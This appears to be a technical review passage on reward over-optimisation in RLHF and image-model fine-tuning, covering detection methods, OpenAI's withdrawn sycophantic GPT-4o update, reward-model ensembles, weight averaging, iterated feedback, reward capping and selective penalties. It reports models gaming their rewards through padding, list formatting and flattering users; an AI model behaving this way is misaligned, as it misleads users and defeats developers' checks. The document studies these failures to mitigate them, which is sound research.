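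Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for unusual outputs instead of particular tricks. Their reward model represents each output as a list of numbers h, and they compute its distance from the outputs of the model before reinforcement learning:

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

where μ is the average of the earlier outputs and Σ describes how they vary. They flag outputs so distant that fewer than 1% of ordinary ones should qualify, and treat a rising share of flags as a reason to stop. Hacked outputs did stand out in their experiments, but GPT-4 decided which outputs counted as hacked. The method would also flag a good output of a new kind.

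A person can search a log much as Wang's agent does. In its successful searches, the agent looked broadly at the run, chose a suspicious behaviour, measured how common it was at widely spaced checkpoints, and then read closely around the point where it began to increase sharply. In one failed search, an earlier version of the agent compared little more than the first and last checkpoints and dated the onset to step 631, although the behaviour had become established around step 116.

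### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update had passed most of OpenAI's checks, but it was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the company's account.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

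The model generally did well in automated tests before the launch, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were mostly concerned with tone and style. OpenAI released the model anyway because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

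The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because it partly measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, on which a model trained to earn approval was likely to do well. The case shows how a held-out test can share the reward's bias even when the raters are real users. It does not establish over-optimisation in the strict sense, because OpenAI published no curves of reward against quality.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day. According to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

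OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before launch. It also committed to treating behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B results look good.

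## Making the reward or the update harder to exploit

Choosing a good checkpoint limits the harm from a flawed reward but leaves the flaw in place for the next run. Developers can also change the reward, the data behind it, the training objective or the update. Most of these changes have raised peak output quality or delayed its decline. The clearest reports of no decline come from fairly short runs.

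### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a set of reward models that score the same output. The members usually learn from the same comparisons but start from different random seeds, so they make somewhat different mistakes, and when one member scores a bad answer too highly, the others may not.

The benefit depends on how the developer combines the scores. Suppose all five members give a good answer a score of 2. A bad answer gets 6 from the members it fools and −3 from the others:

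| Members fooled | Mean score | Lowest score | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | −1.2 | −3 | −7.7 |
| 3 of 5 | 2.4 | −3 | −7.3 |
| 5 of 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The mean score is higher for the bad answer once three ensemble members score it wrongly. Taking the lowest score, called worst-case optimisation, protects against the error as long as one member scores the answer correctly. The last column shows uncertainty-weighted optimisation, which penalises disagreement among members. None of these rules helps when every member is wrong.

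*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared these rules using Gao and colleagues' design. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and the researchers trained ensembles of five 44-million-parameter proxies on the labels. In some experiments they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They then optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter policy.

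With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, ensembles ended with a gold reward about 30% higher than single reward models did on average when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. The two cautious rules showed no decline in gold reward over this range, which extends to 8.4 nats, but the mean over-optimised when the labels were noisy.

PPO was harder to control. Over 3,000 steps without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. The ensemble is therefore most useful for allowing a weaker KL penalty.

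Reward models learn only the differences between scores, so each model in an ensemble can add its own arbitrary constant to its scores for a given prompt. If one model's scores are all 100 points lower than the others', the lowest score always comes from that model, and the ensemble is no better than that model alone. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) fixes this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the scores of each pair of responses towards zero.

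### Mistakes that all the members share

Eisenstein and colleagues also tested how different the ensemble members need to be. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each five times as a reward model. At each size, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. But when scoring the same 16 responses, two models with different pretraining ranked different responses first more than half the time.

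Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they shared pretraining. Summaries selected by 3-billion-parameter reward models beat the base model's 90% of the time when the ensemble's members were pretrained separately, 87.3% when they differed only in fine-tuning, and 85.3% with a single reward model. These gains are modest given the compute needed to pretrain five models.

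With PPO, the gold score still fell in some runs as training continued, mostly with single reward models. With separately pretrained ensembles, it fell only when the members were the smallest size, as measured by a larger T5 model trained on the same preference data. Scores from a PaLM 2 model that had not seen that data showed more decline.

Eisenstein's results are less encouraging than Coste's, possibly because of two differences in design. Eisenstein's reward models learned from human judgements, so every member of an ensemble could pick up the same human biases, whereas Coste's label noise was random. Eisenstein's team also trained each policy roughly to convergence, which gave it more time to find errors that the members shared.

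They found five such errors. In the dialogue task, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied about twice as much from the source. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, since fewer claims meant fewer possible mistakes. In each case, the ensemble behaved much like its members.

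Disagreement between ensemble members is a poor warning here because they all extrapolate in the same direction once outputs are far from the training data. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) formalises this result by showing that, as an ensemble grows, training converges to the policy that is best for the members' average reward. If the members' errors are independent, they cancel and this is the policy the developer wants, but adding members does not remove a shared bias, so training then converges to the best policy for the biased reward.

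An ensemble also multiplies the compute needed for scoring. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses one network with three output layers instead of three networks. Under PPO, this reached a gold reward similar to a full ensemble's and avoided the fall in gold reward seen with a single reward model. But the three outputs share nearly all their parameters, so they are even more likely than separate networks to make the same mistakes on unfamiliar text.

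### Averaging the weights of reward models

An option that takes less compute is to average the reward models' parameters into a single network. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models from the same pretrained network, with different data orders, learning rates and dropout settings, then averaged them. This works because networks fine-tuned from a common starting point stay close enough together that networks with parameters between theirs also perform well, which is not normally true of unrelated networks.

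They argue that averaging weights suppresses quirks more strongly than averaging scores. In a simplified two-layer model, if a fraction p of the reward models learn to use a feature, averaging their scores gives that feature a weight proportional to p. Averaging their parameters gives it a weight proportional to p², because both layers have to use the feature. A useful feature learned by 90% of the models and a quirk learned by 20% would have weights of 0.9 and 0.2 with score averaging, and 0.81 and 0.04 with parameter averaging. Parameter averaging does not reduce a bias that every model learns, because p is then 1. They give summary length as an example of a bias the method would probably reproduce.

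The experiments used PaLM models and the Reddit summarisation task, with a larger PaLM model supplying the preference labels and judging the results. A policy trained against an average of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons with one trained against the best single model, but quality still collapsed eventually. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed the collapse but didn't raise peak quality, perhaps because the four extra models were less accurate.

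Ramé and colleagues compared weight averaging only with a two-member ensemble, so their tests do not show how it compares with a five-member ensemble. Weight averaging also requires members that share a pretrained network, so it cannot use the separately pretrained members that helped most in Eisenstein's tests.

### Why a more accurate reward model can teach more slowly

A reward model that ranks outputs correctly can still be of little use if it gives them nearly equal scores. Suppose a policy gives three answers equally often, with gold rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. One reward model scores them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, in the right order. Another scores them 0.1, 0 and 1, swapping the two worse answers. Under a plain policy gradient with a separate parameter for each answer, the gold reward initially rises 45 times as fast with the second model.

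Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general version. Let V be the variance of the reward over the starting policy's outputs, averaged over the training prompts. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

V^(−1/3)

so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold. The bound applies to the gold reward as well as the proxy. They also prove, for policies with a separate parameter for each output, that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than one that gets almost every ranking wrong. Because V depends on the policy's outputs, the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another. Their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the theory, and in some cases a proxy with more spread gave better results than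 training on the gold reward itself.

Multiplying every score by ten would also increase the variance, so scores need a common scale before they are compared. GRPO rescales scores within each group, but this can amplify noise when the scores are nearly equal.

Reward variance affects how quickly a policy learns but does not prevent over-optimisation. It also complicates the evidence for other remedies, because a change that narrows the spread of scores will delay the decline from over-optimisation to a later training step simply by slowing the policy. In Coste's experiments, PPO had to run twice as long with the largest reward models for a similar reason.

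### Collecting new judgements during training

The remedies described so far reuse a fixed set of comparisons, made on outputs from an earlier policy. A developer can instead pause training partway, collect judgements on the policy's current outputs, train a new reward model and continue. If the policy has started to pad its answers, the new comparisons will include padded answers, and the reward model can learn to score them lower because people dislike them.

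Gao and colleagues predicted the gain from their PPO law, R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the total is

k × (d/k) [ α − β log(d/k) ] = d(α − β log d) + β d log k

The gain over a single run is therefore β d log k, where β is the fitted constant, not the penalty weight. With the earlier invented values α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single run to d = 4 gives a gold reward of 1.23, and four rounds covering the same distance give 4.00.

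The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add across rounds. Under these assumptions, the peak with k rounds is k times as high as with one and comes at k times the distance. That is hard to believe, since the remaining room for improvement must shrink at some point. The prediction also cannot hold for very small steps, where the law breaks down.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this procedure. In each round, they tuned a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy for 6,000 PPO steps, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions. They ran most variants with eight random seeds. In the first round, the gold reward fell below its starting level once divergence exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences.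 Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and every variant still showed some over-optimisation after the fourth.

Training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. Part of that gain comes from having more data, which also helps in a single round. But reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons did much better than the first-round model, so fresh data helps even when the amount stays the same.

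The starting policy also mattered. Gao's formula describes a policy that continues from where the last round stopped. When Wolf and colleagues did this, the policy over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered. Its average gold reward was no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting from the base model each round was most reliable, because the policy did not keep behaviour learned by over-optimising in earlier rounds. The results support collecting new judgements but not the predicted β d log k. A developer who wants to continue from the previous policy should at least start from a checkpoint saved before that policy's gold reward declined.

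Combining reward models from different rounds was no better than using the latest one when the reward models had 70 million parameters. At 160 million, ensembles came close to the results from pooling all the data.

*RRM* (Liu et al.) improves the data without new judgements by adding artificial comparisons designed to break the link between preference and irrelevant features. This raised a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 80.61% to 84.15%, and the length-controlled win rate of a model trained on its choices from 33.46% to 52.49%. Liu et al. trained that model with DPO, so the result gives little evidence of how the reward would hold up under long reinforcement learning.

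### Capping the reward

Some methods leave the reward model unchanged and alter how much the policy gains from a high score. In Moskovitz and colleagues' constrained version of PPO (2023), the developer first finds the reward level at which further increases stop improving quality, then trains the policy only up to that level. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) describes the aim as keeping optimisation within the range where the reward model is reliable.

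In the three-answer example from the discussion of KL-penalised training, the gold reward peaked at 0.44, when the average proxy reward was about 0.81. Capping the average proxy reward at 0.81 stops the policy at that peak but cannot raise the peak. Capping each individual score at 2 works better because it lowers the harmful answer's score from 6 to 2, the same as the good answer's. The base model gives the good answer 99 times as often as the harmful one, and KL-penalised training preserves that ratio when their scores are equal. As the KL penalty weakens, the gold reward rises towards 1.95 and never falls.

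Both caps depend on information the developer may not have. Finding the right cap for the average score requires gold measurements during a trial run, and the right cap may change when another reward alters what the model produces. A cap on individual scores works only if the developer knows how high a good output should score.

A softer cap, called PAR, sets the reward to the probability, under the Bradley-Terry model, that a judge would prefer the response to a reference response. This is σ(r(y) − r(reference)), which always lies between 0 and 1. A response that scores 2 points above the reference gets 0.88 and one that scores 6 points above gets 0.998, so raising the score further adds almost nothing to the reward. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* attributes PAR's stability to the bound on the reward. GRPO's normalisation would undo much of the benefit. If four responses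 score 5, 6, 7 and 8 points above the reference, their PAR rewards differ by less than 0.007, but after division by the standard deviation their advantages range from −1.64 to 0.91.

### Pessimism about unfamiliar outputs

Coste's cautious rules are pessimistic because they lower the reward when it is uncertain. The reward model itself can also be trained to be pessimistic. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model both to predict the labelled preferences and to give low scores to responses that a policy would choose by maximising that model's reward. This training lowers high scores that the data do not support, since doing so does not make the predictions worse, while preserving the scores of responses that resemble ones people preferred.

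Training a full policy against a reward model that keeps changing is unstable, so the method instead uses rejection sampling, which draws several responses and selects among them by reward. This simplifies training, but it finds only responses that the starting model already writes fairly often, whereas reinforcement learning may later find others.

A pessimistic reward discourages excellent but unusual answers along with unusual answers that exploit the scorer, because the two look much alike. Accuracy tests do not reveal this drawback.

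### Training on several rewards at once

Adding a second reward can block a shortcut that raises the first reward but lowers the second. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator with CLIP score as the only reward. The score rose by 7.3% in 400 steps, while two measures of human preference fell by 2.8% and 4.4%. If the reward had included those measures, their decline would at least have counted against the CLIP gain.

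The usual way to combine several rewards is to add them with fixed weights, but the weights don't always have the expected effect. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a run in which correct syntax made up 60% of a Llama model's reward. The model's syntax score was 0.662, compared with 0.926 under another reward design. It had collapsed onto a narrow range of outputs, most of which broke the rules. A Qwen model responded better to the same weighting.

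Normalisation can also change the weights. If each reward is divided by its own standard deviation within a group, its effective weight is

w / σ

where w is the chosen weight and σ the standard deviation for that prompt. Take two equally weighted rewards, accuracy with a spread of 0.5 and length with a spread of 0.05. Each point of length then counts ten times as much as a point of accuracy. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) suggests this as one reason why a method that normalises rewards separately learned less well than its own. When all four responses in a group had the correct format, that reward dropped out and trivial differences in length gained a large weight. Normalising over the whole batch reduces the problem.

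Ba and colleagues set a target for each prompt instead of using a single weighted target. They generate candidate images for the prompt and find the Pareto front, which contains every candidate for which no other is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. If three candidates score (0.6, 0.9), (0.8, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.6) on two rewards, the first two are on the front and training moves the third towards them. This target is achievable for that prompt, whereas a global target may require scores that only a shortcut can reach. For rewards that predict human preferences poorly, the front stays fixed. A vision-language model also checks for early signs of damage. When it finds them, the system removes the responsible reward and returns to an earlier checkpoint.

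People preferred the resulting images in nearly 80% of comparisons. Only 17.1% of the images beat the baseline on all four rewards, though this was 3.4 percentage points more than with the strongest competing method. Like DRaFT, the method needs differentiable rewards.

### Changing the update in diffusion models

For image generators, researchers have also changed how they apply the reward to the denoising steps. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) attributes part of the problem to methods that ignore the order of these steps, and introduces TDPO-R, which assigns rewards step by step. TDPO-R also periodically resets the active neurons in its critic, or value network, because they tended to preserve what the critic had learned early in training, while dormant neurons seemed to protect against over-optimisation.

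In Yan and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, TDPO had a higher PickScore than DDPO but less varied images at a similar aesthetic score.

GRPO-Guard, a method from 2025, corrects PPO's clipping for flow models. Suppose an update has shifted the centre of a denoising step by a total of s standard deviations. For an image drawn from the old policy, the log of the probability ratio is then

s z − s²/2

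where z is a standard normal draw. With s = 4, the log-ratio is negative for about 98% of draws. The ratio is usually below 1, so it seldom reaches the upper clipping limit that should restrain updates towards high-scoring images, even though the policy has moved a long way. GRPO-Guard normalises the ratio at each step before clipping. This restores the limit on individual updates, but the policy can still drift over many batches, so it should slow over-optimisation and not prevent it.

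Kim and Sim address the reward's sensitivity to tiny changes in the image. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare reward hacking to adversarial attacks, in which an invisible change to an image transforms a classifier's answer. They replace each score with the lowest score nearby, which they approximate by moving the image a short distance ρ in the direction that lowers the reward fastest:

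r( x − ρ ∇r(x) / ‖∇r(x)‖ )

With this method, an image whose score drops from 0.9 to 0.4 after a slight change counts for less than one whose score drops from 0.8 to 0.75. The method also applies this idea to small changes in the generator's parameters.

To check the premise, they tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on HPSv2 with DRaFT and measured how far the reward dropped under such changes. Larger drops went with lower scores on PickScore (correlation −0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67). These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because all the measurements come from successive stages of training, and any two quantities that drift steadily in opposite directions will have a strong negative correlation. The method also needs the reward's gradient, which a black-box scorer doesn't provide. A developer with such a scorer could score several slightly altered copies of each image and keep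 the lowest score, but this multiplies the number of scorer calls.

### GARDO's selective penalty

A uniform KL penalty restrains good changes along with bad ones. GARDO, introduced by He and colleagues, penalises only the images whose rewards look doubtful. It ranks each batch by the training reward and by two other scorers, the LAION aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. An image's doubt score is the fraction of the batch it beats on the training reward minus the average fraction it beats on the other two. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the training reward but only 30% and 20% on the others therefore scores 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. Penalising roughly the most doubtful 10% was enough to prevent most of the damage.

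GARDO also resets the reference model when the KL divergence passes a threshold, or after a set number of steps. To preserve variety, it multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group. If two images each have an advantage of 1 and distances of 0.40 and 0.05, their advantages become 0.40 and 0.05, so the update reinforces the near-copy only weakly. Negative advantages stay the same, so GARDO doesn't favour bad images for being unusual.

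The following results are for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. PickScore, HPSv3 and diversity are the fairest measures for comparison, because GARDO uses the other two scorers during training:

| Training run | Score on the trained task | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.58 (text), 0.63 (GenEval) | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| Text, uniform penalty, 600 steps | 0.86 | 22.45 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
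| Text, GARDO, 600 steps | 0.92 | 22.41 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| Text, GARDO, 1,400 steps | 0.96 | 22.31 | 9.51 | 21.03 |
| GenEval, uniform penalty, 2,000 steps | 0.81 | 22.5 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GenEval, GARDO, 2,000 steps | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

With GARDO, the model learned as fast as it did with no penalty and avoided most of the harm. On GenEval, HPSv3 was 9.27 with GARDO and 6.73 with no penalty. GARDO's score was still below the base model's, and the uniform penalty did better on both preference scores. The uniform penalty's lower task score may only reflect slower learning, since Liu and colleagues reached 0.95 on GenEval with a uniform penalty by training for longer. GARDO's clearest advantages are therefore speed and, on GenEval, variety.

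GARDO did not remove over-optimisation in the two text-rendering runs. Between 600 and 1,400 steps, the reward rose from 0.92 to 0.96 while PickScore, HPSv3 and diversity all fell slightly, which is the usual pattern.

Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, with no other remedy, raised HPSv3 from 8.11 to 8.32 on the text task and hardly affected the reward. This change is worth making because it requires no extra computation, but it reverses only a little of the damage from over-optimisation. Training on a weighted sum of the text reward and GARDO's two extra scorers improved text rendering much more slowly, so here the extra scorers were more useful for identifying doubtful images than as additional rewards.

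### How far the tests reach

Nearly all of this evidence relies on other models as judges. Coste and Wolf used the same 7-billion-parameter gold model, and the model that judged WARM had also labelled WARM's training data. The scorers in the image studies share some training data and design with the rewards. The choice of judge matters because, in Eisenstein's results, the PaLM 2 judge detected declines that the T5 scorer missed. Ba's human comparison is stronger evidence of quality, but it does not show what would happen with further training.

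The length of training limits the conclusions just as much. Coste found no decline over 3,000 PPO steps with a small penalty, and GARDO's scores had begun to fall by 1,400 steps. A method that learns more slowly will also look safer at any fixed number of steps. To tell whether a remedy improves the reward or only slows learning, researchers would need to train with and without it until people judge that quality has fallen in both runs, then compare the peak quality of each.
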